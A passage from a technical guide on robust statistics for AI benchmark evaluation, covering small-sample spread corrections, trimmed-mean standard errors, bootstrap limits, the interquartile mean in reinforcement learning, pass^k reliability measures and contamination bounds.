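In small samples the MAD is too low on average. With three runs, one of the three distances is always zero, because the median is itself one of the runs. Sn and Qn are also biased, and their biases jump between odd and even numbers of runs because the rank of the chosen distance does too. The table gives the factors to multiply each estimate by. The MAD factors follow from simulations by Park and colleagues, and the Sn and Qn factors come from code by Maechler.

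| Runs | MAD | Sn | Qn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.487 | 1.851 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 1.360 | 0.954 | 0.513 |
| 5 | 1.217 | 1.351 | 0.844 |
| 6 | 1.190 | 0.993 | 0.612 |
| 7 | 1.138 | 1.198 | 0.859 |
| 8 | 1.128 | 1.005 | 0.670 |
| 9 | 1.101 | 1.131 | 0.873 |
| 10 | 1.096 | 1.000 | 0.720 |

With three runs, the choice of estimator makes no difference, because all three reduce to the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring scores, and the correction multiplies that gap by about 2.2 in each case. The smaller gap is a very unreliable measure of spread, since two scores can easily be close by chance. A rule that flags any score more than three uncorrected MADs from the median will flag one of the three runs whenever the larger gap is more than 4.4 times the smaller. This happens 33% of the time when all three scores are sound and normally distributed, and using the corrected MAD only lowers the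 rate to 23%. A flag based on scores alone is therefore nearly useless with three runs unless the gap is enormous.

### How robust spreads fail

A spread estimate can also break down by falling to zero. On a benchmark of 20 tasks, scores move in steps of 5 points, and a model that passes the same 12 tasks nearly every time might score 60 in six of ten runs and 55, 65, 40 and 10 in the other four. Because more than half the scores tie, the MAD, Sn and Qn are all zero, and every run that didn't score exactly 60 is infinitely many units away.

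The manual for Adler's package, *Robust estimation in very small samples*, calls this "implosion". When a sample is too small for the package's main estimator of spread and the MAD has imploded, the package uses the mean distance from the median, multiplied by about 1.25. In the 20-task example, this gives a spread of 10 points, so 40 is only two units below the median and masking returns. Setting a minimum spread works better here. With a minimum of 5 points, the value of one task, 55 and 65 are one unit from the median, 40 is four and 10 is ten.

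Bad runs with similar scores cause a related failure. If two of three runs crash in the same outage and score 12.4 and 12.8, while the third scores 60.0, the median is 12.8 and the corrected MAD is 0.9. The rule then deletes the only good score because it is more than 50 corrected MADs from the median. If five of ten runs crash at about the same point, Qn can be just a few points even though the scores form two groups almost 50 points apart. This is because 20 of the 45 pairs fall within a group, and Qn depends only on the fifteenth smallest distance. The MAD of the same ten scores would be about 35 points, which is at least large enough to show that something is wrong.

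The MAD also assumes symmetry, as NIST notes, because it pools distances above and below the median. Sound scores become lopsided near the ends of the scale, because a model that passes almost everything has much more room to score lower than higher. In an extreme case, where sound scores tail off exponentially below a ceiling, about 6% of them lie more than three MADs below the median, compared with about 0.1% of normally distributed scores. NIST recommends Sn for asymmetric data because it needs no centre. But a flagging rule that allows the same distance on both sides of the median still assumes symmetry, whichever estimate of spread it uses.

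### The standard error of a trimmed mean

The 20% trimmed mean of the ten scores is 59.7, and a reader will want to know how far chance could have moved it. Its standard error follows from its influence function, which, apart from the divisor 1 − 2α, is just x after winsorizing. The average of IF(x)², which in large samples is n times the estimate's variance, is therefore the variance of the winsorized values divided by (1 − 2α)², and the standard error is

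SE = s_w / ((1 − 2α)√n)

where s_w is the standard deviation of the winsorized sample.

Winsorizing the two lowest and two highest scores in the example gives 58.4, 58.4, 58.4, 59.2, 59.6, 60.0, 60.4, 60.8, 60.8 and 60.8. Their standard deviation is 1.03, so the standard error is 1.03/(0.6 × 3.16) = 0.54. The standard 95% interval uses Student's t distribution with n − 2k − 1 degrees of freedom, here 5, which gives a multiplier of 2.57. The interval is 59.7 ± 1.4, or 58.3 to 61.1. The plain mean of the same scores has an interval of ±11.1.

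SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure*, which credits the method to Tukey and McLaughlin (1963), uses a slightly different divisor and gets 0.56. It also states that the data must come from a symmetric distribution. Crashes make the distribution asymmetric, and the interval doesn't account for the half point they take off the estimate.

If the evaluator trims too little, the interval widens. With k = 1, winsorizing leaves two copies of 41.8 in the sample, s_w rises to 7.8, and the result is 57.7 ± 7.3.

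Software can miscalculate the standard error when αn is not a whole number. The R function *trimciv2* rounds the number of trimmed scores down but still divides by 1 − 2α, using the requested α. For eight runs and 20% trimming, it drops one score (12.5%) from each end but divides by 0.6 instead of 0.75, which makes the standard error 25% too large. Replacing α with k/n, where k is the number of scores dropped from each end, avoids the problem.

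Treating the six surviving runs as the whole sample underestimates the standard error. Their standard deviation is 0.86, and dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 0.35, about a third too small. Trimming kept these runs because they were in the middle, so they vary less than sound runs do. With many normally distributed runs and 20% trimming, this method gives 56% of the true standard error, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 73% of the time. Oliveira and colleagues prove that the survivors' standard deviation gives valid intervals when the trimmed share shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but dropping four runs out of ten is far from that condition.

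### The bootstrap with few runs

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. It draws n runs at random, with replacement, from the n observed runs and recomputes the estimate. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. It works for any estimator, which made it attractive in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended it, together with the interquartile mean, for studies with three to ten training runs. Agarwal and colleagues checked it by training one algorithm 200 times on a set of Atari games and drawing 10,000 small subsets of those runs. This simple version of the bootstrap had the best coverage of the versions they compared, but its intervals were too narrow with three runs.

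When each run gives a single score, a "95%" bootstrap interval for the mean of three runs contains the true value only 75% of the time, assuming sound scores are symmetric around that value. Resampling the three scores with replacement gives 27 equally likely draws. One picks the lowest score three times, and another picks the highest three times. Each is 3.7% of the draws, more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. It misses the true value when all three scores fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time. Agarwal and colleagues resampled separately within each of 26 games, which produces far more distinct combinations.

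Bad runs cause a second problem, because a resample can contain more of them than the original did. The median of ten runs withstands four bad ones. The example has only two, but 3.3% of resamples contain five or more, again above 2.5%, and the lower end of the bootstrap interval for the median drops to 50.5. The 20% trimmed mean can drop only two disrupted runs, and 32% of resamples contain three or more. The lower end of its bootstrap interval falls below 50, whereas the winsorized formula put it at 58.3. The formula is the better choice for a small set of run scores that includes one or two crashes.

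### Deleting runs or reducing their weight

After using a robust estimate of the spread to flag the two disrupted runs, an evaluator can delete them and average the rest. In the example this gives exactly 60.25, which is better than any of the robust estimates, because the flags happen to be right and the bad runs' scores are far from those of the sound runs.

Borderline runs are harder to handle. Suppose a ninth run scoring 56.6 joins the eight sound runs. The median is now 60.0 and the MAD is 1.19, so the ninth run is just inside three MADs, and the evaluator keeps it and reports a mean of 59.8. If that run had passed one task fewer and scored 56.4, it would have been just outside, and the evaluator would have dropped it and reported 60.25. Failing one more task would therefore have raised the reported mean by 0.4 points. Huber's estimator gives the same answer in both cases, because both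 scores lie beyond its threshold and have the same influence on the estimate. The bisquare estimate changes slightly, but without a jump.

Deleting runs also affects the stated interval. The usual formula treats the remaining runs as if they were the only ones the evaluator had made. It doesn't account for the scores themselves having decided which runs stayed, or for the different deletions that another set of runs would have led to. For example, three of the sound scores, 59.6, 60.0 and 62.2, have a mean of 60.6 with a standard error of 0.8. The uncorrected MAD rule flags the 62.2, and deleting it leaves a mean of 59.8 with a standard error of 0.2, so the result looks four times as precise even though the deleted run was sound.

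With many sound, normally distributed runs, deleting those more than three robust standard deviations from the median lowers the true coverage of a 95% interval to about 94%, which few people would worry about. A cut-off of two standard deviations lowers it to about 88%.

Standard errors for estimators that reduce weights account for the weighting. For an M-estimator, the same influence-function argument gives a variance equal to the average squared pull divided by n and by the square of the average slope of ψ. For Huber's estimate of 59.6 in the example, the average squared pull is 2.41 and the average slope is 0.7, because seven of the ten runs lie within the thresholds. The standard error is therefore √(2.41/(10 × 0.49)) = 0.70, compared with the 0.43 an evaluator would report after deleting the two disrupted runs. The smaller figure is justified only if those runs were external failures,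 which the evaluator must establish with evidence other than the scores, such as the logs.

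## Which results to trim, and what trimming throws away

Running a model ten times on 500 tasks produces 5,000 pass/fail results, 500 task pass rates and ten run scores. Software can trim any of these lists, but trimming the pass/fail results or the task pass rates usually changes the quantity being estimated. A trimmed mean of the run scores still estimates the model's true capability, as the plain mean of the sound runs does.

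### Trimming single attempts

Suppose a model passes a share p of a very large number of attempts. Sorted from lowest to highest, the results are a block of 0s, which makes up a share 1 − p of the list, followed by a block of 1s, which makes up a share p. A trimmed mean that drops a share α at each end removes only 0s from the bottom and only 1s from the top, provided both blocks are larger than α. Of the original results, a share 1 − 2α remains, and p − α of that consists of passes. The trimmed mean is therefore

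(p − α) / (1 − 2α)

If p is below α, trimming removes every pass and the estimate is 0. If p is above 1 − α, it removes every fail and the estimate is 1.

For the interquartile mean (IQM), α is 25%. A model that passes 60% of attempts gets an IQM of (0.60 − 0.25)/0.50, or 70%. Models that pass 80% and 90% of attempts both get 100%, and any model that passes less than 25% gets 0%.

| True pass rate | 10% trimmed mean | 20% trimmed mean | IQM | Median |
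|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 25% | 16.7% | 10% | 0% |
| 60% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 70% | 100% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These errors are systematic, so more attempts do not shrink them. For pass rates between 25% and 75%, the IQM matches the pass rate only at exactly 50%. It also doubles the differences between models in this range, so models at 55% and 60% appear at 60% and 70%. The two models are no easier to tell apart, because the IQM doubles the chance variation too.

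Trimming also doesn't separate external failures from wrong answers, because both score 0. If 6% of attempts fail at random for external reasons, a model that would otherwise pass 60% of attempts passes 56.4%, and its IQM is 62.8%. The IQM is slightly closer to 60% than the plain mean is, but only because the failures lower the score and trimming raises it, so the two errors partly cancel. For a model that would otherwise pass 40%, both errors lower the score, giving a pass rate of 37.6% and an IQM of 25.2%.

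### Voting on each task

Some evaluators would rather clean up each task separately, by making five attempts and counting the task as passed if at least three succeed. This majority vote is the median of five 0s and 1s. If the model passes the task with probability p and the attempts are independent, the vote comes out as a pass with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.3 the three terms are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, so the vote is a pass 16.3% of the time on a task that the model passes 30% of the time. For p = 0.7 the vote is a pass 83.7% of the time. Dropping one result at each end and averaging the middle three distorts the pass rate in the same way, but less, and gives an expected score of 0.222 when p = 0.3.

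The size of the error over a whole benchmark depends on how the model's passes are distributed among the tasks. A model that passes every task with probability 0.6 and a model that always passes 60% of the tasks and never passes the rest both have a true capability of 60%. After a majority vote over five attempts per task, the first scores 68.3% and the second 60%. With many more attempts per task, the first model's score would approach 100%.

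Voting corrects scattered external failures on tasks where the model's own result never varies. If 6% of attempts fail at random, a task that the model would otherwise always pass is recorded as a pass in 94% of attempts, and voting over five attempts raises this to 99.8%. On a task that the model would otherwise pass half the time, the failures lower the pass rate to 47%, and voting lowers it further, to 44.4%.

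Whether a vote is safe therefore depends on how many tasks have mixed results, and for some current models most do. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business workflow tasks and reports 20 attempts at each task for a range of models. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 passed 17.6% of the tasks every time and failed 6.1% every time. It had both passes and failures on the remaining 76%, and these are the tasks whose pass rates a vote would distort.

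### Where the failures fall

Trimming run scores doesn't change the quantity being estimated, but it helps only when external failures are concentrated in a minority of runs. Suppose a model with a true pass rate of 60% is run ten times on 500 tasks, and 300 of the 5,000 attempts (6%) fail for external reasons. The model would have passed 180 of those 300, so the mean drops by 3.6 points to 56.4% however the failures are spread across runs, while the median run score depends on how they are spread.

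| Where the 300 failures fall | Mean of run scores | Median of run scores | IQM of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one run | 56.4 | about 60 | 62.8 |
| Scattered at random | 56.4 | about 56.4 | 62.8 |
| All ten attempts at each of 30 tasks | 56.4 | about 56.4 | 62.8 |

If all the failures fall in one run, that run scores about 24 while the other nine stay near 60, and any estimator that withstands one bad run gives a result close to 60. If the failures are scattered across the runs, each run loses about 30 attempts and none looks unusual. The mean, the median, the trimmed means and Huber's estimator then agree with one another but are all 3.6 points too low, so their agreement is not evidence that the runs were sound.

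The order in which a harness runs the attempts can alone produce the last row of the table. Some harnesses finish all ten attempts at a task before starting the next task. A short outage then ruins every attempt at a few tasks, which lowers all ten run scores because each run includes one attempt at each task. If the harness had completed one run before starting the next, the same outage would have damaged only one or two runs, and the median would have changed little. Evaluators who plan to use a robust estimate of run scores should therefore schedule the runs one after another.

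Trimming the 500 task pass rates would not fix the estimate in the last case either. The 30 lost tasks have no passes in ten attempts, just like tasks that are too hard for the model, so dropping the lowest pass rates removes both kinds. Dropping the highest removes tasks that the model can do. Even if no tasks were lost, trimming tasks would change the benchmark. Suppose a model always passes 40% of the tasks, passes another 40% half the time and never passes the remaining 20%. Its true capability is 60%, but the IQM of its task pass rates is 65%.

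Robust estimates of run scores work well when failures ruin whole runs. When failures are scattered, the evaluator has to remove individual attempts, which requires evidence about what caused the failures. A vote on each task can replace that evidence only if the model almost always passes or almost always fails each task. When failures are concentrated on particular tasks, the evaluator has to find those tasks and repair or rerun them.

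### The interquartile mean in reinforcement learning

The main precedent for trimming in AI evaluation is the interquartile mean (IQM), which Agarwal and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning, where scores are numerical rather than pass/fail. Much of their evidence came from Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an algorithm two to three hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. They trained each of five published algorithms 100 times on every game, which produced 2,600 scores per algorithm. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human.

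The scale has no upper limit, so one extreme score can distort the plain mean. On a larger benchmark of 55 Atari games, two algorithms scored above 50 on the game James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as playing every game at human level would. Many researchers therefore averaged the runs for each game and reported the median of those averages. But the median depends on only the middle one or two games, and an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it.

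The IQM pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Even three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores, which is plenty to trim.

To compare the two measures, Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100. The median's 95% confidence interval was still wide with 50 runs, and the IQM's was much narrower. They also took two sets of runs of the same algorithm, SPR, and multiplied one set's scores to simulate an improvement of known size. With the median, a 25% improvement became statistically defensible only at 25 runs, and a 10% improvement only at 100. The IQM needed far fewer runs. The median was also biased in small samples: SPR's expected median differed by 0.05 between three and 100 runs, and its expected IQM by 0.006. For comparison, SPR's advantage over one competitor was 0.08.

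This is strong evidence against the median of game averages, but it gives little reason to use the IQM on a pass/fail benchmark. No task on such a benchmark can score above 1, so no single task can dominate the mean, which is already the quantity we want to estimate. Pooling passes and fails as Agarwal and colleagues pooled game scores would produce the distorted figures derived above.

Pooling also makes the IQM trim games as well as runs. Scores usually differ more between an easy game and a hard one than between two runs on the same game, so the lowest quarter of the list comes largely from the hardest games. A game with more runs also takes up more of the list. *FERPO* (2026), which presents a training method for simulated robots, has 7 to 20 runs per task in one comparison across 22 tasks. It weights the runs before trimming so that each task counts for 1/22 of the list.

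Other studies use the name IQM for trimming at a different level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) computes the IQM separately in each environment, dropping the two best and two worst of nine training runs and averaging the middle five. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) pool games and runs for their AI agents. For human players, they take the IQM of each person's games, which reduces the effect of a lapse of attention, and then the plain mean over people, which keeps the weak players in the result. A reported IQM is hard to interpret unless the report also states which set of scores was trimmed.

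### When the low runs are real

Trimming assumes that extreme results carry little information about what is being measured. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is often false in reinforcement learning. They trained many agents with DQN, a standard algorithm, and saw rare catastrophic failures in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, where the agent should land a spacecraft, some agents flew off and kept losing points until the time limit. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. The algorithm, rather than a server crash, caused these failures, and in the view of Patterson and colleagues, removing the bad agents means "simply ignoring its shortcomings".

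A small sample can miss the same failures even without trimming. In PuddleWorld, another of their environments, about 5% of DQN's training runs ended with very low scores. The chance that ten runs include none of these is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In one such sample, the estimated mean was far too high, and four of the confidence intervals they computed missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and about 30 for a good estimate of the mean. When a sample does include a bad run, a trimmed mean discards it, and the estimate is again too high.

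Patterson and colleagues draw a comparison with rat maze experiments, where researchers commonly exclude animals that perform badly after several retries. The justification is that scientists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge about their outliers, and neither does an evaluator who has only a low run score.

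The objection has less force for reruns of a finished model than for new trainings. A training run can fail as a whole, because a problem early in learning affects everything the agent does later. A rerun of a finished model on 500 tasks averages 500 attempts that are normally independent. For a 60% model, chance alone gives run scores a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so the run that scored 12.6 in the invented example is more than 20 standard deviations below 60. Something must have affected hundreds of attempts at once. Usually that will be an outage, but if the attempts share a machine, the agent may have caused it by filling the disk or deleting a shared file. In that case the low score is the model's own failure, and trimming it overstates the model's capability.

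On a benchmark of 20 tasks the same standard deviation is 11 points, and a run that scores 40 is unremarkable.

### The case for typical performance

The IQM can still be defended as a measure of typical performance. Blüml and colleagues point out that on Atari games, a few unusually good runs can raise the mean above what an algorithm normally achieves. They prefer the IQM because it emphasises behaviour that is consistent across training runs.

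The mean can be a score that hardly any agent gets. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, where the agent must rock a car out of a valley. Most scored around −450 and a smaller group around −250. The mean was about −425, which falls between the two groups.

Typical performance is the right target for a developer who can train an agent several times, test the results and discard the bad ones, because a collapsed run then wastes only some computing time. The IQM is too optimistic for someone who can train only once, or who cannot tell a bad agent from a good one before putting it to work, because they may have to use the agent that a collapsed run produced.

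The two targets can rank methods differently. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) present an exploration method in which an agent chooses goals that are both new to it and within reach. The full method multiplies a novelty score by a reachability score, and one variant adds them instead. Their main measure is coverage, the share of the space that the agent has visited, averaged over training. They ran each method 20 times in each of 13 environments. The additive variant collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes, yet it ranks second by IQM and fifth by median.

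The IQMs below are theirs. The medians and means follow from the average coverage they report for each environment.

| Method | IQM | Median of environment averages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.860 (1st) | 0.870 (1st) | 0.802 (1st) |
| Additive variant | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.825 (5th) | 0.766 (3rd) |
| Variant that may change its goal at every step | 0.835 (3rd) | 0.826 (4th) | 0.776 (2nd) |
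| Variant that keeps one goal per episode | 0.825 (4th) | 0.849 (3rd) | 0.746 (4th) |
| AdaGoal, a competing method | 0.787 (5th) | 0.858 (2nd) | 0.714 (5th) |

A collapse that the IQM discards can still lower the median, normally the most robust measure, because this is a median of environment averages, each of which is a plain mean over 20 runs. On the maze PointMaze-H, the collapsed runs pulled the additive variant's average down to 0.774, compared with 0.939 for the full method. This moved the maze from the upper half of the 13 environments to the lower half, and the median fell from about 0.87 to 0.825. Both collapses lowered the mean, but the one on the other maze, AntMaze-H, did not affect the median, because that environment was at the bottom of the list anyway.

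Yang and colleagues count the result in the IQM's favour, since the IQM measures typical performance "without being driven by either tail". That description is fair, but a reader choosing between the variants would want to know about the collapses, which the IQM alone does not show. The IQM also reflects little of the performance in the hardest environments. Each method's pooled list has 260 scores, and the IQM drops the lowest 65, which include nearly all of those from AntMaze-H whether or not the method collapsed there.

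One remedy is to print a second figure that keeps the low scores. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, report the IQM together with the optimality gap, a measure that Agarwal and colleagues also recommended. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target γ, with scores above the target counting as no shortfall:

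optimality gap = average of max(γ − x, 0)

In the optimality gap, a very high score on one task cannot make up for a low score on another, and a collapsed run counts in full. For passes and fails with a target of 1, the gap is the share of attempts that failed, or one minus the plain mean. Any trimmed result on a pass/fail benchmark should therefore appear alongside the ordinary pass rate.

### Average, typical or dependable

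The choice of measure should depend on how someone will use the model and how much a failure matters to them. A company that sends each of 1,000 jobs to a model once, and has a person redo the failures, needs to know how many jobs will fail. It can work this out from the mean pass rate, whether the failures come from a few tasks the model cannot do or from occasional failures on many tasks. True capability refers to this mean pass rate. For a fixed model, the right way to estimate it is with the mean or a robust centre of run scores, rather than the IQM of attempts.

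Other users need the model to succeed every time. An agent that processes refunds unattended has to handle the same kind of request correctly over and over, so a 90% pass rate may be useless. The common measure for this is pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents under simulated production faults, takes its definition of pass^k from an earlier benchmark, τ-bench. If a model passes a task with probability p, pass^k for that task is pᵏ.

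The benchmark averages pᵏ over the tasks, which generally gives a higher figure than raising the average pass rate to the k-th power. Two models can both have an average pass rate of 50% but very different pass^8 scores. If a model always passes half the tasks and never passes the others, its pass^8 is 50%, compared with 0.4% for a model that has a 50% chance of passing each task.

An evaluator who has made n attempts at a task and seen c passes can estimate pass^k by counting groups. Of all the ways to pick k of the n attempts, the estimate is the share in which every attempt passed:

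C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Eight attempts with six passes form 28 pairs, and 15 of those pairs contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.54. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, uses this estimator and notes that the estimator predicts fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions.

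A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu interpret the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign that a model can produce some solutions, but not consistently. At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k are equal, and Bjarnason and colleagues show that pass@1 is exactly the mean of the run scores. The difference between pass@k and pass^k grows quickly with k. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, pass@3 scores are two to three times the pass^3 scores.

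Rankings can change as well. *Bank-World* gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. A Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once (a pass@8 of 76%) and an Opus model passed 17 (68%), but Opus passed six tasks all eight times (a pass^8 of 24%) and Gemini passed none. In the results of *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by average pass rate (58.3%) but second by pass^20 (46.9%), while Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 (93.9%) but a pass^20 of only 17.6%. A trimmed mean would not have shown these differences, because it drops the highest and lowest results, where they lie.

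When outcomes are graded rather than pass/fail, the corresponding measure is the average of the worst outcomes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this conditional value at risk and recommends reporting it for safety-critical tasks, for instance as the mean of the worst 5% of delays or constraint costs. Agarwal and colleagues suggested a similar measure for game scores, the mean of the lowest 25% of runs, all of which the IQM discards.

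Measures of dependability such as pass^k are extremely sensitive to external failures, because one dropped connection among k attempts makes the whole group fail. If a share ε of attempts fails at random for external reasons, pass^k is multiplied by (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 6%, a task that the model would otherwise pass every time has a pass^8 of 61% and a pass^20 of 29%, although its average pass rate is still 94% and its pass@8 is practically 100%. Trimming cannot repair pass^k, because it would remove the failures that pass^k is meant to count. An evaluator who reports pass^k has to identify the external failures by their cause and replace those attempts before computing anything.

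## What is guaranteed when failures strike at random

In the invented example, most robust estimates fell about half a point below the mean of the sound runs when two of the ten runs had outages. When outages ruin whole runs at random, mathematical results limit the size of this kind of error and show which part of it more reruns can remove. Below, n is the number of runs, ε the contamination share, μ the centre of the sound run scores and σ their standard deviation. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations above 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, even at temperature zero, so the worked figures use σ = 1.5 points.

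### A part that shrinks and a part that does not

For a good robust estimator T, the results have a common form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|T − μ| ≤ C·σ·(√(log(1/δ)/n) + b(ε))

Here C is a constant and log is the natural logarithm. The first term is the usual effect of chance, and it shrinks as the number of runs, n, grows. The second term, b(ε), does not depend on n, so more runs cannot reduce the error below it. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) calls this term the "cost of contamination".

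*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) gives an explicit error bound for the median of normally distributed scores. If 1/√n + ε is small, the error is at most 2.57σ × (1.36/√n + ε) with 95% probability. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.37σ for 1,000 runs and 0.29σ for 10,000, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.26σ.

The floor exists because different mixtures of sound scores and failures can produce the same data. Suppose one model's sound scores are normal around 60.00 and another's are normal around 60.42. The two bell curves overlap so much that if 10% of each model's runs are bad and fall where the other model's curve is higher, both models can produce the same distribution of scores. An evaluator could not then tell them apart even with a million runs, and any estimate must miss at least one of the two centres by at least 0.21 points, or 0.14σ. In large samples the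 median is never off by more than this, so no estimator has a lower floor than the median for normal scores.

### How the floor depends on the sound scores

The floor is higher when the evaluator can assume less about sound scores. The table gives the floor under three assumptions, leaving out constant factors. "Sub-Gaussian" scores have tails at least as thin as a normal distribution's, but their distribution can be lopsided.

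| Assumption about sound scores | Lowest possible floor | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.2 | Floor for the median of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | εσ | 0.10σ | 0.20σ | εσ |
| Sub-Gaussian | εσ√log(1/ε) | 0.15σ | 0.25σ | ε^(2/3)σ |
| Finite variance only | σ√ε | 0.32σ | 0.45σ | σ√ε |

An evaluator who assumes only that the variance is finite can't rule out that rare low scores are genuine. Suppose nine runs in ten score 60 and one in ten scores 55, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the low runs are genuine, μ is 59.5. If they are failures, μ is 60. More runs would only show the same proportions. The two values of μ differ by σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), or a third of σ at ε = 0.1, which is where the square root in the table comes from. Lugosi and Mendelson use a similar ambiguity to prove that no estimator can do better. In their argument, an adversary lowers the highest scores to a ceiling,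 and the result looks just like an untouched sample from a distribution that has that ceiling.

Run scores are close to the normal case. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, study contaminated counts of passes, assuming that every attempt has the same probability p of passing. With m attempts per run, the error of the best estimator is of the order

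√(p(1 − p)/m) × (1/√n + ε) + (1/m) × (1/n + ε)

For m = 500 and p = 0.6, the square root is 2.2 points and 1/m is 0.2 points, so the first part dominates. No number of reruns can halve the floor, but using four times as many tasks would roughly do so, as long as the longer runs are no more likely to fail.

At the other extreme, m = 1 and each observation is a single pass or fail. If 60% of attempts pass and up to 10% of the results are contaminated, the model's own pass rate could be anywhere from 55.6% to 66.7%, however many attempts there are. Cho and colleagues give the example of a list of 10% ones and 90% zeros, which could come from a pass rate of 10% or from a pass rate of zero with 10% contamination. Combining attempts into runs narrows the range from eleven percentage points to a fraction of a point, provided the failures ruin whole runs.

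### The guarantee for the trimmed mean

Oliveira and colleagues prove a bound of this form for the trimmed mean. They allow an adversary to look at all the sound scores and replace up to εn of them, so random outages are a mild case. Their rule is to drop

k = ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈log(4/δ)⌉

scores from each end, where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down, ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and 1 − δ is the confidence level. If the sound scores have a finite variance, the error is then at most a constant times σ(√ε + √(log(4/δ)/n)). Thinner tails give a lower floor without any change to the rule.

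The proof first bounds the contaminated trimmed mean using only the original sound scores. Replacing b scores can shift the sorted list by at most b places, so when k is at least b, the contaminated trimmed mean lies between two lopsided trimmed means of the original scores. One drops the lowest k − b and the highest k + b scores, and the other drops the lowest k + b and the highest k − b.

Once the scores at the two cut-offs of a lopsided mean are fixed, the scores between them behave like independent draws from the sound distribution, restricted to that range. Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded draws strays from its expected value, then gives the part of the error that shrinks with n. The extra ⌈log(4/δ)⌉ in the rule matters because one end of the lopsided mean may have only that many scores trimmed, and trimming fewer could leave a very wide range.

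The last step is to bound how far restricting the range moves the centre. Cutting a share ξ off a distribution shifts its mean by at most σ√ξ/(1 − ξ). Since ξ is roughly 2ε plus a term that shrinks with n, this shift produces the floor of order σ√ε.

With ten runs, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, log(4/δ) is 4.4, so k = 1 + 5 = 6, and it is impossible to drop six scores from each end of a list of ten. The theorem also has a condition on the sample size, which first holds at about 40 runs for the same ε and confidence level. With ten runs and ε = 0.1, this condition fails at every confidence level.

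Trimming two of ten runs can still be reasonable. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for a worst-case guarantee, and the first step of its proof works for any number of runs. If two of ten runs are bad and k = 2, the trimmed mean must lie between the average of the lowest six and the average of the highest six of the scores that the ten runs would have had without failures. For normally distributed scores, these limits are on average 0.6σ, or 0.9 points, from the centre.

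Only an adversary who ruins the highest-scoring runs can push the estimate down to the lower limit. When outages hit runs at random, the average shortfall is 0.38σ, or 0.57 points, close to the half point in the invented example. In large samples with ε = 0.1, random failures can move the median by 0.14σ and targeted ones by 0.25σ. The difference between random and targeted failures would matter in practice if, for instance, longer runs tended to score higher and were also more exposed to outages.

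### Other guarantees, and how many runs they need

Lugosi and Mendelson prove a similar bound for an estimator that sets its cut-offs from one half of the data, clips the other half at those cut-offs, and averages the result. The share to clip at each end is 8ε + 12·log(4/δ)/N, where N is half the number of runs. With ε = 0.1, the first term alone is 80%, so the two cut-offs would cross for any number of runs. With ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the rule becomes usable at about 250 runs. An upper limit on ε can be used when ε itself is unknown, but the floor is then correspondingly higher.

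For the median of means, de Juan and Mazuelas prove that the floor of order σ√ε is the best possible when only the variance is finite. Their theorem for this case requires at least 369 runs at 95% confidence. For lopsided distributions with thin tails, they prove that no block size gets the floor below the order of ε^(2/3)σ. The block means are centred on μ, but their median can differ from μ, which shifts the estimate. For symmetric distributions such as the normal, this difference vanishes, and small blocks lower the floor to the order of εσ. Blocks sized for the finite-variance case keep the higher floor even on normal data.

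The trimmed mean, by contrast, reaches the best floor for sub-Gaussian scores in general, but with light trimming it does slightly worse than the median on normal scores. This is because, if it drops little more than a share ε of the scores at each end, bad scores just inside the cut-offs can lie far from the centre and still count in full, while the median gives them no more influence than any other score.

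*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) gives a bound for sub-Gaussian scores that does apply to ten runs. With one bad run and 10% trimming, the error is at most 3.1σ, or 4.6 points, with 96% probability. This guarantee is weaker than that of a single run known to be sound, which is within 2σ of the centre about 95% of the time. The bound's constants come from a proof that covers every possible adversary, and the typical error is far smaller.

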